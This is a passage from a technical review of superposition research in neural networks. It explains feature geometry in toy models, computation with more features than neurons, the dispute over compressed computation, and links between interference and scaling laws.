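The best network spreads points on a sphere to minimize this sum. This resembles the Thomson problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere. But while electrons repel each other at every distance, two features at an angle of 90 degrees or more add nothing to the sum, because the ReLU removes negative interference. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees apart, and reaching 2m requires arranging them as m opposite pairs. Opposite pairs therefore store the most features possible without interference when only one feature is active, which helps explain why the networks settled on 1/2 so often.

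The pentagon stores five features in two dimensions, one more than two opposite pairs can hold. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so the dot products of any feature with all five (including itself) are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The squares add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

If one feature is present with value x, its two neighbours each wrongly show 0.31x. For rare features, the expected loss from these false readings is about 0.318p across all five features. Two opposite pairs would avoid the false readings but leave out the fifth feature, for an expected loss of about p/3, or 0.333p, so the pentagon is only about 5 per cent better. A negative bias improves the pentagon further. Multiplying every length by 1.2 and setting each bias to −0.45 would remove the false readings completely, but any feature with a value below 0.31 would then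 read as zero. The trained networks fell between these two settings, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer weights.

(Researchers in singular learning theory later used these polygons to study phase transitions in learning.)

### Why the fractions add up to the number of dimensions

Elhage and colleagues noticed that when features were packed efficiently, their dimensionalities added up to m, the number of dimensions. They did not explain why. Fred Zhang's explanation used leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a table of data matters. The leverage score of feature i is

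τ_i = max_u (W_i · u)² / Σ_j (W_j · u)²

where u may be any direction. It is 1 if W_i is at right angles to all the other features. A standard theorem states that the scores always add up to the rank of W, which is at most m. Zhang pointed out that if the features are spread evenly in all directions, the maximum occurs where u points along W_i, and the leverage score then equals the dimensionality.

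The dimensionality D_i is the value of this ratio in the direction of W_i, so it cannot exceed the maximum, τ_i. The dimensionalities of all features therefore add up to at most m, for any weights and any data.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), written mainly at Redwood Research, shows exactly which networks reach the limit. It uses the same measure but calls it capacity. A set of directions reaches the limit only if it splits into blocks at right angles to one another, with the directions inside each block spread evenly. The triangle and the opposite pair are two such blocks.

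They also proved that any list of capacities between 0 and 1 is possible if the capacities sum to m. Geometry alone therefore gives no reason to expect 1/2 or 2/5 rather than, say, 0.43. The preferred fractions must come from the loss, and a different loss could produce different ones.

Mathematicians would call each evenly spread block a tight frame. Frame theory, the study of sets with more vectors than the space has dimensions, is decades older than the toy model. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) applied it to the toy model in *Spectral Superposition*, using the matrix F = WW^T, known as the frame operator. Renumbering the features changes W^T W but not F. Their example has five features in three dimensions: rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, and heads and tails form an opposite pair. F multiplies every vector in the plane of the triangle by 3/2 and every vector on the line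 of the pair by 2. The inverses of these numbers, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the features in each group.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that when the dimensionalities add up to the maximum, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of F, which is a set of directions that F stretches by the same factor. Scherlis and colleagues had already proved a similar result with their blocks. The newer work adds a classification of the shapes by their symmetries and a measure of how a feature is divided among eigenspaces. The measure applies to any weight matrix, including those of language models. But a column of a language model's matrix may not correspond to any feature, whereas each column in a toy model is a known feature.

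### Which features get a dimension

Scherlis and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why so many features get either a whole dimension or none. They treated capacity as a fixed total of m units to divide among the features, with at most one unit for each. At the best division, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount, λ, for every feature that has a fractional share. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss further. A feature keeps a full unit if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ, and it gets nothing if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less than λ.

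Superposition also depends on how a feature's gains change as it gets more capacity. Sharing dimensions can be worthwhile if those gains diminish. If they grow instead, it is better to give some features a full dimension and drop the others, and superposition does not occur.

To calculate these returns, the researchers changed the model. Their network has to output a single number, the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of its neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and there are fewer neurons than features. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

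(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

The first part is the error in how strongly the network weights each feature, and the second is interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of an input. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for values that are usually zero and occasionally large. As k rises, interference matters less relative to the weighting error.

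Scherlis and colleagues solved this model completely. If k is less than 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none, but if k is greater than 3, features whose importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions. For an input that is present with probability p and, when present, uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero, k = 9/(5p), so superposition is possible only when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 found in the two-feature case, although the two networks perform different tasks.

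Suppose there are six features, three neurons and p = 0.1, and five of the features are equally important. By their formulas, the sixth gets no capacity if it is less than 0.18 times as important as the others and a whole dimension if it is more than about 2.1 times as important. In between, its share rises smoothly with its importance.

Scherlis and colleagues compared the quadratic model with Anthropic's 2022 model, using three activation functions for each, and found the same broad regions in every case. In Anthropic's model, however, a feature's capacity (its share of a dimension) stays close to 1/2 over a large part of the diagram instead of rising smoothly. They explained the difference by the size of the blocks. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions sit in one large block, where capacity can take any value but each feature's squared length must be proportional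 to its capacity. The best solution to the quadratic task has this proportion anyway. Anthropic's model has many small blocks, which leave the lengths freer, and this seems to lower the loss.

The size of the blocks affects how easy the network is to interpret. If the blocks are small, one can choose axes that each stand for only a few features, but if there is one large block, every axis mixes many features.

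### Thousands of equal features

In *The Persian Rug* (2024), the physicists Aditya Cowsik and Kfir Dolev, with Alex Infanger, considered the opposite extreme from the two-feature case. They studied networks with up to 8,192 features, all equally important, equally sparse and independent. They also let the network use different matrices to compress and expand, so W^T W becomes a general matrix M.

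In the trained networks, M was very regular. With 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were all about 1.29, the biases were all about −0.18, and the other entries looked like random noise around zero. These numbers were more uniform in larger networks.

The output for feature i then takes a simple form:

ReLU(a(x_i + ν) + b)

Here ν is the total interference from all other features. Because it is the sum of thousands of small terms, it behaves like normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The whole network reduces to three numbers: a, b and σ.

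Training can adjust a and b freely, but σ has a minimum. Scale M so that its diagonal entries are 1. Since the information passes through only m dimensions, the squares of all the entries of M must add up to at least n²/m, or n/m for an average row. One unit of that is the diagonal entry, and the rest is interference. Each feature's value has variance p/3 − p²/4, the same expression as in the two-feature case, so

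σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

With ten features per dimension and p = 0.01, σ is at least 0.17 for features that range from 0 to 1. σ reaches its minimum only if M stretches m perpendicular directions equally and removes all others, which again means a tight frame.

Cowsik and colleagues then built such a matrix by hand from a table of ones and minus ones whose rows are all perpendicular to one another. Its pattern looks like a Persian rug. They optimised only a and b, and the loss closely matched that of the trained networks, although the trained weights have no such pattern. The individual angles between features don't affect the loss, as long as the interference adds up to the right amount of noise.

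Cowsik and colleagues used the three-number formula to derive how the loss depends on r = m/n. If r is much smaller than p, the loss per feature is about p/3, no better than ignoring the features. If r is much larger than p, the loss is of order p²/r, up to logarithmic factors. The 2022 paper had shown that superposition helps when features are rare, but gave no formula for how much. Cowsik and colleagues also proved that no other function applied to each output separately could improve on their result by more than logarithmic factors, because the noise hides the feature's exact value. Compressed sensing algorithms avoid this limit because they use all the numbers together.

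In a tight frame of n equal-length vectors in m dimensions, every feature has a dimensionality of m/n, so values such as 1/2 and 2/5 are not special. This seems to conflict with the 2022 experiments, where dimensionalities clustered at such fractions even though there were also many more features than dimensions. The comparison is inexact because those networks used one matrix for both encoding and decoding and had only 400 features. In the newer experiments, too, smaller networks were less uniform when features were rare and dimensions scarce. The distinct shapes may therefore fade in larger networks.

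The researchers observed the regularity of M in trained networks and then solved for the best regular network, but they did not prove that every optimal network is regular or that training must produce one.

### How many active features the network can read

Cowsik and colleagues found that most of the remaining error is in the sizes of the features, not in which features are present. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) removed size from the problem by making every feature either 0 or 1. The network succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the features that are present. This is easier than reconstructing the features' values, but it allowed them to prove guarantees for particular sets of directions.

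Their test works feature by feature. Suppose up to k features are present. If feature i is absent, the worst false reading comes from the k features that overlap with it most positively. If it is present, the worst loss of signal comes from the k − 1 features that overlap with it most negatively. A bias can separate the two cases only if these two amounts add up to less than ‖W_i‖². Some choice of biases makes the network right on every input with at most k features present if and only if every feature passes. The comparable condition in compressed sensing is hard to check.

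The best directions for this purpose form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of unit vectors has an overlap of the same size, ignoring sign. The triangle is an example, and it can handle any two of its three features at once. The pentagon does not qualify because its overlaps are 0.31 and −0.81. For 50 features in 25 dimensions, the overlap is 1/7. With k features active at once, the worst-case interference terms add up to k/7 + (k − 1)/7, which is less than 1 only for k up to 3.

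In general, this worst-case limit grows as the square root of m. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved a better guarantee for random inputs. If the features are independent and the directions form a tight frame with small overlaps, the network is very likely to succeed when the number of features present is at most on the order of m/log n. In their example with 50 features and 25 dimensions, the network correctly reads an input with six features present, twice the worst-case limit.

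The 2022 paper used compressed sensing to show that recovering k features takes at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. The new theorem shows that, for typical inputs, about k log n dimensions are enough to detect which features are present. Recovery and detection are different tasks, but together the results suggest that a single ReLU needs few more dimensions than the minimum, at least for detection.

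Because of the constants, the guarantee for random inputs beats the worst-case guarantee only in very large networks. With 10,000 dimensions, a million features and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee for random inputs covers about 49 active features, while the worst-case guarantee would cover 50 if an equiangular tight frame of that size exists. Both numbers are lower limits, so real performance may be much better.

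### When features are not equal

The shapes and their fractions appeared in experiments in which all features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues then varied how often one of the five features in a pentagon occurred. The other four moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. When it became rare enough, the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represented the rare feature. The pentagon has only a small advantage over two pairs, so this collapse is not surprising. Correlations between features also change the arrangement.

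The solution by Cowsik and colleagues also needs features to be equal and independent, because otherwise three numbers would not describe the whole network. Scherlis and colleagues allowed features to differ in importance but still required them to be independent. Zhang's argument and the theorem about blocks make no assumptions about the data, and the worst-case test by Ivanitskiy and colleagues assumes only that features are either on or off.

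Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model. They thought superposition itself was more likely to carry over to real networks. Later solutions support both views. Every version of the model used superposition when features were rare enough, but the small shapes were missing from the quadratic model and made no difference to the loss in the largest networks. Even in the original model, the shapes depended on the details of training. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of the paper's authors, later found that the shapes became cleaner when more features competed for the same dimensions and with longer training.

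## Computing with more features than neurons

A layer can store a feature just by passing it on, but to compute with features it has to produce new ones, such as a feature that is present when "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present. A weighted sum cannot calculate this AND exactly, so the layer needs a nonlinear step, and each neuron provides only one. A layer performs computation in superposition when it calculates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, with tolerable error.

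The toy model of superposition doesn't show that a network can compute with more features than neurons. It compresses n features into m numbers, but each of its n outputs has its own ReLU. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network, which has 40 neurons for 100 inputs, comes closer. Computing |x| exactly takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network could have handled only 20 inputs without sharing neurons between them, but it represented more than 40.

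The experiment left open how efficient such sharing can be. The inputs reached the network uncompressed, each in its own coordinate, and every output again had its own ReLU to remove interference. Some inputs also mattered less than others, so the network could handle those badly with little effect on the loss. And testing a network of only one size cannot show whether the number of functions grows in proportion to the number of neurons, with its square, or faster still.

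### ANDs from overlapping sets of neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which efficiency is easy to measure. A layer receives a list of m on-off features, at most s of them active, and must compute the AND of every pair. The paper grew out of *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a lightly edited set of private notes that three of the paper's four authors had posted on a forum.

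One neuron can compute the AND of two features, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way takes 499,500 neurons, one per pair.

Hänni and colleagues instead connected each neuron to a random selection of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. Each neuron then outputs zero unless at least two of its features are active. The average output of all the neurons connected to both A and B indicates whether both features are active.

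Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to any given feature with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons connect to both feature A and feature B. About 10 of these also connect to a third feature C, and about one connects to both C and a fourth feature D.

| Active features | Outputs of the 100 neurons for "A and B" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | all 0 | 0 |
| A and B | all 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | ninety 1s and ten 2s | 1.1 |
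| A and C | ten 1s, the rest 0 | 0.1 |
| C and D | one 1, the rest 0 | 0.01 |

The average is close to 1 when A and B are both active and close to 0 otherwise. The layer uses the same 10,000 neurons for all 499,500 pairs, and each neuron contributes to about 5,000 of them. This works only because few features are active at once. If A and ten other features were active but B was not, the average would be about 1, wrongly indicating that B was active too.

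Sparser connections reduce the interference, but they also leave fewer neurons to average for each pair, so the layer has to be wider. Hänni and colleagues proved that the width needed for an error of at most ε grows only like a power of log m, divided by ε². Their proof uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε², which for ε = 0.1 is less than one neuron per pair only when there are at least several hundred thousand features. The example needs far fewer neurons because its numbers are averages, while the theorem limits the error for every pair, including the worst one.

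The theorem also uses a strict definition of computing a feature. A fixed weighted sum of the neurons must come within ε of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. A weaker definition would require only that some threshold separates the inputs with the feature from those without it. But then the two groups could lie so close together that the next layer could not compute anything from the feature, and Hänni and colleagues gave an example of this.

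If the inputs are in superposition, the layer also has to read them from their overlapping directions. It can do this in the same step by multiplying the two weight matrices together, but the readings then contain interference. The theorem for this case requires a width of order √m, ignoring logarithms, while the paper's abstract gives a larger figure, m^(2/3).

### ANDs in random networks

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights already contains every pairwise AND. To read "A and B", one adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. If only A is active, the two groups output the same amount on average and cancel. If both are active, the two weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is positive.

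Gradient descent therefore starts with something close to the right circuit, which makes it more plausible that trained networks use such a circuit. The theorem also implies that these circuits are harder to detect. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts the feature from a layer's activations. If random weights are enough for a probe to find an AND, finding one is poor evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this explains why Marks could find the exclusive or of arbitrary features in language models.

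### Errors that build up over layers

In a network with several layers, later layers have to compute with the slightly wrong outputs of earlier ones. If each layer triples the error, an initial error of 0.01 grows to 0.81 after four layers, and a 0 can no longer be distinguished from a 1.

The network cannot avoid this by choosing better directions for its features, because interference has a minimum, as Cowsik and colleagues showed for the toy model. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, gave the minimum for any linear reading of F features in d dimensions. If each reading is scaled so that a feature registers as 1 when it alone is active, the average squared interference between two features is at least

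W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For 100 features in 50 dimensions this is 0.0101, so a typical interference term is at least about 0.1.

Random directions come very close to the minimum possible interference, so a trained network has little to gain from a cleverer arrangement. Reaching the minimum also doesn't show that an arrangement is good. For example, if each of the d dimensions has two features pointing in the same direction along it, interference is at the minimum, but no decoder can tell the two features in a pair apart.

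A nonlinear step can remove small errors that a linear reading cannot. If an on-off feature has a reading of 0.1, it is almost certainly absent, and if it has a reading of 0.9, it is almost certainly present. The function ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2) turns 0.1 into exactly 0 and 0.9 into exactly 1. Giving every feature its own pair of neurons would take more neurons than there are features, so Hänni and colleagues designed a correction layer in which features share random sets of neurons. The layer reduces small errors by a fixed factor. If that factor were ten, an error of 0.01 that grew to 0.03 in one layer would shrink to 0.003 in the next.

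A network of width d can imitate a Boolean circuit on about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithms, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. A width of 10,000 would allow about a million features. The circuit may have many steps, each taking two network layers, and the result is right on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. This works only if each feature is either on or off. If a feature could take any value between 0 and 1, a reading of 0.9 might be correct, so the network could not distinguish errors from true values.

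### How many features a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead asked how small a network can be if it has to compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition.

The lower bound comes from counting. Once a network's architecture is fixed, what it computes depends only on its parameters. Two different lists of ANDs therefore require different parameters, and B bits of parameters can represent at most 2^B lists. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, which give about 499,500^1000 ordered lists of 1,000 ANDs. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 18,930, so some lists require at least that many bits. A network with a single square weight matrix and 8 bits per weight therefore needs at least 49 neurons, compared with 1,000 if each AND had its own neuron.

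Adler and Shavit proved that the same order of growth holds even if the network may make some mistakes. They also built a network that comes close to the bound, for inputs in which the number of active features stays below a constant:

| | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At least | order √(m′ log m′) | order m′ log m′ |
| Enough | order √m′ · log m′ | order m′ (log m′)² |

The construction makes no errors, so it can run for many layers without correction. The network it requires grows quickly with the number of active features: with v of them, it is larger by a factor of about v·2^v·log m.

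It follows that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.4 million, ignoring constants. Storage has no comparable limit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer can therefore hold far more features than it could ever compute. (The linear limit that Elhage and colleagues took from compressed sensing applies when the number of active features grows with the total.)

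The counting argument applies to every program controlled by a string of parameters. It does not rely on directions, neurons or any particular activation function, so it would still hold if the linear representation hypothesis were false. Like most counting arguments, it shows only that some lists of functions need many parameters. The AND of all pairs is a single fixed function, with no choice of which pairs to include, which is why Hänni and colleagues could compute it with fewer neurons than the bound would suggest. Their set-up selects a particular AND through the weights used to read it out, which they do not count.

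Adler and Shavit's network handles inputs differently depending on how many outputs each one affects. If no input affects more than the fourth root of m′, the number of outputs (about 32 for a million outputs), the network sends each input to small overlapping groups of neurons, one group for each output that depends on it. Inputs that affect more outputs require other techniques. This construction also requires sparse inputs. A single layer that computed arbitrary ANDs in superposition on every input, sparse or not, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption in complexity theory.

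Bushnaq and Mendel, then at Apollo Research, extended the idea from ANDs to whole networks, an approach called circuits in superposition. They showed how to pack many small networks into one large one, provided only a few of them are active at a time. The large network's total parameter count limits how many fit. A layer 1,000 neurons wide has a million weights, while a layer ten neurons wide has 100. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the large layer could therefore hold on the order of 10,000 small ones, with 100,000 neurons in total. Its capacity grows with the square of its width, as Adler and Shavit found for ANDs.

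As with ANDs, the small networks interfere with one another. Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, built on a 2025 sequel to this work and removed the error completely when exactly one small network is active. The construction divides the large layer into separate blocks of memory and adapts the ping-pong buffer, a programming technique that alternates between two blocks. Gibson notes that it does not directly extend to several active networks.

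### The compressed-computation dispute

Whether training produces such circuits is a separate question. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example in a small network they had built to test parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network's weights into meaningful parts. The network had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with only 50 neurons. After training, it achieved a lower loss than the obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest.

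Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different reason for the low loss. Braun and colleagues had represented the 100 inputs by random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons and added them to the output. The network read the output back along the same overlapping directions, so each value contained traces of the other 99 inputs.

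This has the same effect as changing the task from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The 50 neurons could lower the loss by reproducing part of Mx, without computing any extra ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M and found that the network's advantage grew and shrank with it, and disappeared when M was zero. The neurons' directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with M's 50 largest eigenvalues. A solution the researchers designed from M alone reproduced the general pattern of the losses but performed worse than the trained network.

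The experiment with M at zero is the strongest of these results, because the effect disappears when the suspected cause is removed. It shows that the original network was a bad example of computation in superposition, but leaves open whether training can ever produce it.

### Why the loss function matters

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried again in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had co-written both earlier papers. The two researchers removed the residual connection, so that M was zero, and trained the network on the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss) instead of the average square (L² loss). Each input was active 2 per cent of the time, so two were active on average.

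This could matter because a higher exponent penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. One error of 0.8 and sixteen errors of 0.2 have the same sum of squares, 0.64, but the fourth power of the single error is 0.41, while those of the sixteen add up to only 0.026. A network that ignores half its inputs makes a few large errors, while one that shares neurons makes many small ones, so raising the exponent favours sharing. The theoretical constructions also make many small errors, since they keep every error below a limit and get almost nothing exactly right.

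With L² loss, the network computed half of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the others, but with L⁴ loss it computed all of them about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the spread of the error across features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio was 0.999 for L² and 0.031 for L⁴. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave results similar to L⁴.

The trained network turned out to be simple. Each input strongly activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, a set the researchers call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input to the neurons in its codeword are about 0.34, and its other weights are about −0.02. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto another's codeword, the largest output was always the one for the second input. The output weights are close to the pseudoinverse of the input weights,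 a standard generalization of the matrix inverse.

They then rebuilt the network with only three adjustable numbers, one for weights inside the codewords, one for weights outside them and one for the scale of the output. They did this with the trained network's codewords and with codewords of their own design:

| Network | L⁴ loss compared with the trained network |
|---|---|
| Designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 times |
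| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 times |
| Fifty functions exact, a constant for the rest | about 26 times |
| Fifty functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 times |
| Random network | about 56 times |

The gap between the trained network and the two that compute only 50 functions is convincing evidence that the trained network shares neurons among functions. Bhagat and colleagues' explanation for the earlier network cannot apply here, because M is zero. The random network's result shows that much of this performance came from training. The trained network's outputs are too small, however, at about 81 per cent of the correct value. The researchers attribute this to interference, because an active input leaks into the outputs of others that share its neurons, and smaller outputs leak less.

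The network computes two functions per neuron, which is modest compared with what the theory allows. The constructions are interesting because this ratio grows with the size of the layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network with 1,000 inputs and 500 neurons, which has the same ratio, but they checked only that the errors were evenly spread. They say the codewords resemble the random sets of Hänni and colleagues, although the tasks are different.

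Borobia and colleagues found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks of their own. They calculated how many features can be active before at least one of them becomes impossible to detect by any weighted sum with a threshold. With twice as many features as neurons, the networks gave these results:

| Training | Reliable detection with 50 neurons | With 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| L⁴ loss | up to 4 active features | up to 10 |
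| None (random directions) | up to 3 | up to 8 |
| L² loss | fails at 1 | up to 1 |

These are worst cases, so typical inputs may be easier. Even so, L⁴ training improved on random directions by only one or two features. The relative advantage shrank from 42 per cent at 50 neurons to 18 per cent at 400. Borobia and colleagues could not tell whether this was a real limit or whether the larger networks needed longer training. More strikingly, L² training left the features harder to detect than in an untrained network.

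### Other circuits found in trained networks

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Gibson with the first toy model in which computation in superposition arises through training. In Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), a small ReLU network has to identify which inputs are active and output the same value for each, whatever the input's size. A Bloom filter stores a set compactly in a list of bits. Each item is assigned several positions in the list, and adding the item switches on the bits at those positions. An item counts as a member if all its bits are on, so the filter occasionally accepts an item that was never added, because other items have switched on the same bits.

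Gibson's network similarly gives each token a sparse binary pattern, and its hidden layer approximately combines the patterns of the active tokens. Its error falls faster with width than the polynomial rate Gibson would expect from ordinary superposition. Gibson writes that the network is not yet fully explained. The two studies ran at about the same time and found similar codes for different tasks, which makes it less likely that either result is an accident of its set-up.

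One earlier candidate came from *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), which trained a network with a restricted number of neurons on Hänni and colleagues' own task, the AND of all pairs. The network also learned binary weights, but in a dense circuit, where many neurons contribute to each AND. An appendix reports that a network with a frozen random first layer produced a similar pattern of output weights, and that the binary weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. The result therefore fits the theorem about random networks well, but it gives less evidence that training discovers a special circuit.

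Adler and Shavit report that they and their colleagues later found the groups of neurons from their construction, one for each output, in small networks after ordinary training. Red Hat's *How neural networks might actually think* (2025), an article about that work, explains that the researchers began with simple logical expressions and studied the structure of the weights rather than the geometry of the activations. If networks do learn the technique without anyone building it in, then a construction from complexity theory correctly predicted what a network would learn.

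The forum post *Computation in superposition* used a task closer to recalling facts, in which a network had to recognise which first and last names belong together. The post compared a trained network with a handmade one and found that the trained network only partly used the handmade one's mechanism.

### Evidence from language models

The evidence from full-size language models is much weaker. In 2023 Heimersheim and Mendel looked for signs of error correction in GPT-2. They perturbed its activations slightly and found plateaus, regions where the output hardly changed. A network that corrects errors should behave this way, but a network might also be insensitive to small changes for some other reason. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus weak evidence.

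Their construction also implies that a network that uses superposition heavily should have few sparse features confined to only one or a few neurons. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each AND is spread over about 100. Earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues found that language models represent some word pairs on small sets of neurons, which fits this prediction poorly.

Borobia and colleagues measured the interference between directions in 40 matrices from released models. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are wide one-layer networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The other 16 came directly from a language model's MLP layers. All 40 had more interference than random directions would, by 0.6 to 20 per cent. For autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model, the excess was less than 1 per cent. The extra interference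 therefore seems to come from what the model learned, although only one model had such a copy for comparison. The measurements don't show what the model computes with these directions.

A more direct test would need to show that later layers use more computed features than there are neurons, because a probe can find ANDs that the network doesn't use, even when the weights are random. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that many features in real models may be neither binary nor sparse, and that their view of computation could turn out to be "thoroughly confused". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test interpretability methods on their network, since they now know most of how it works. They don't yet know whether networks with several layers learn anything like a correction layer.

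## Scaling laws, adversarial examples and comparisons between networks

Researchers have used interference between features to address questions outside interpretability, such as why larger language models have lower loss and why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Some of their explanations require only that feature directions overlap, while others depend on details of the toy model.

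### Why larger models have lower loss

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows. The usual formula, called a scaling law, is

L = C/N^α + L₀

where N is the number of parameters and L₀ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, α is about 0.35, so doubling the number of parameters removes about 22 per cent of the avoidable loss.

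Most theories trace this power law to the data. If a few features are very common and most are rare, and a model learns the common ones first, each increase in size adds features that matter less. The exponent then depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed that the exponent comes from geometry instead. Liu and colleagues trained the toy model of superposition on features of unequal frequency, varying the number of dimensions, m, while keeping the number of features fixed. They controlled superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features, which they call weak superposition. When they reversed the setting so that it pulled the length of every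 feature's vector towards 1, the network represented all the features with overlaps, which they call strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model drops. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, where a > 1, the total frequency of all features after the m-th is proportional to 1/m^(a−1), and the loss falls at the same rate. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

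Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions averages 1/m. If the axes are chosen so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/m. Borobia and colleagues' minimum for interference is also about 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions.

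With m = 1,000, the average squared overlap is 0.001 and a typical overlap is about 0.032. Doubling m to 2,000 lowers these to 0.0005 and 0.022. The error that one active feature causes in another's output is proportional to their overlap, and the loss is the square of the error, so doubling m halves the loss.

In toy networks with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, the loss under strong superposition fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions. Cowsik and colleagues' formula for equally common features gives roughly the same rule once the network has enough dimensions.

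The rule has an exception when a is above about 1.5. Only about m²/2 features can have overlaps this small, and the rest overlap more. Those remaining features then seem to dominate the loss, which falls roughly as 1/m^(2(a−1)). Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their results and explained its two extremes, but they did not solve the model.

They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and took its direction from the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent a of about 1, well within the range where the loss should fall as 1/m, where m is the model's width (the number of dimensions in the residual stream). The average squared overlap between tokens roughly followed 1/m,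 and the models' loss on four collections of text fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, so a loss exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 0.88 for width.

| Case | Avoidable loss proportional to | Removed by doubling m |
|---|---|---|
| Weak superposition, a = 1.2 | 1/m^0.2 | 13% |
| Strong superposition | 1/m | 50% |
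| Four families of open models | 1/m^0.91 | 47% |
| Chinchilla models | 1/m^0.88 | 46% |

The overlaps are weak evidence that superposition causes the scaling law. The vectors for over 50,000 tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would also give the 1/m scaling. The exponents are more informative, but a rival theory predicts the same exponent. In a 2024 model by Song and colleagues, many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging them makes the loss fall inversely with width. Liu and colleagues reply that this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

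*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, says the measurements support an interpretation of the output matrix but do not prove what drives the loss in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the features' statistics change. The test would also help distinguish the geometric theory from the data-based ones, which predict that the exponent changes with the data.

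Wider models are usually deeper too, so the fits cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss also falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to similar layers averaging out one another's errors, a mechanism that does not involve superposition. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that at a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must have fewer layers.

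Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined the effects in one formula:

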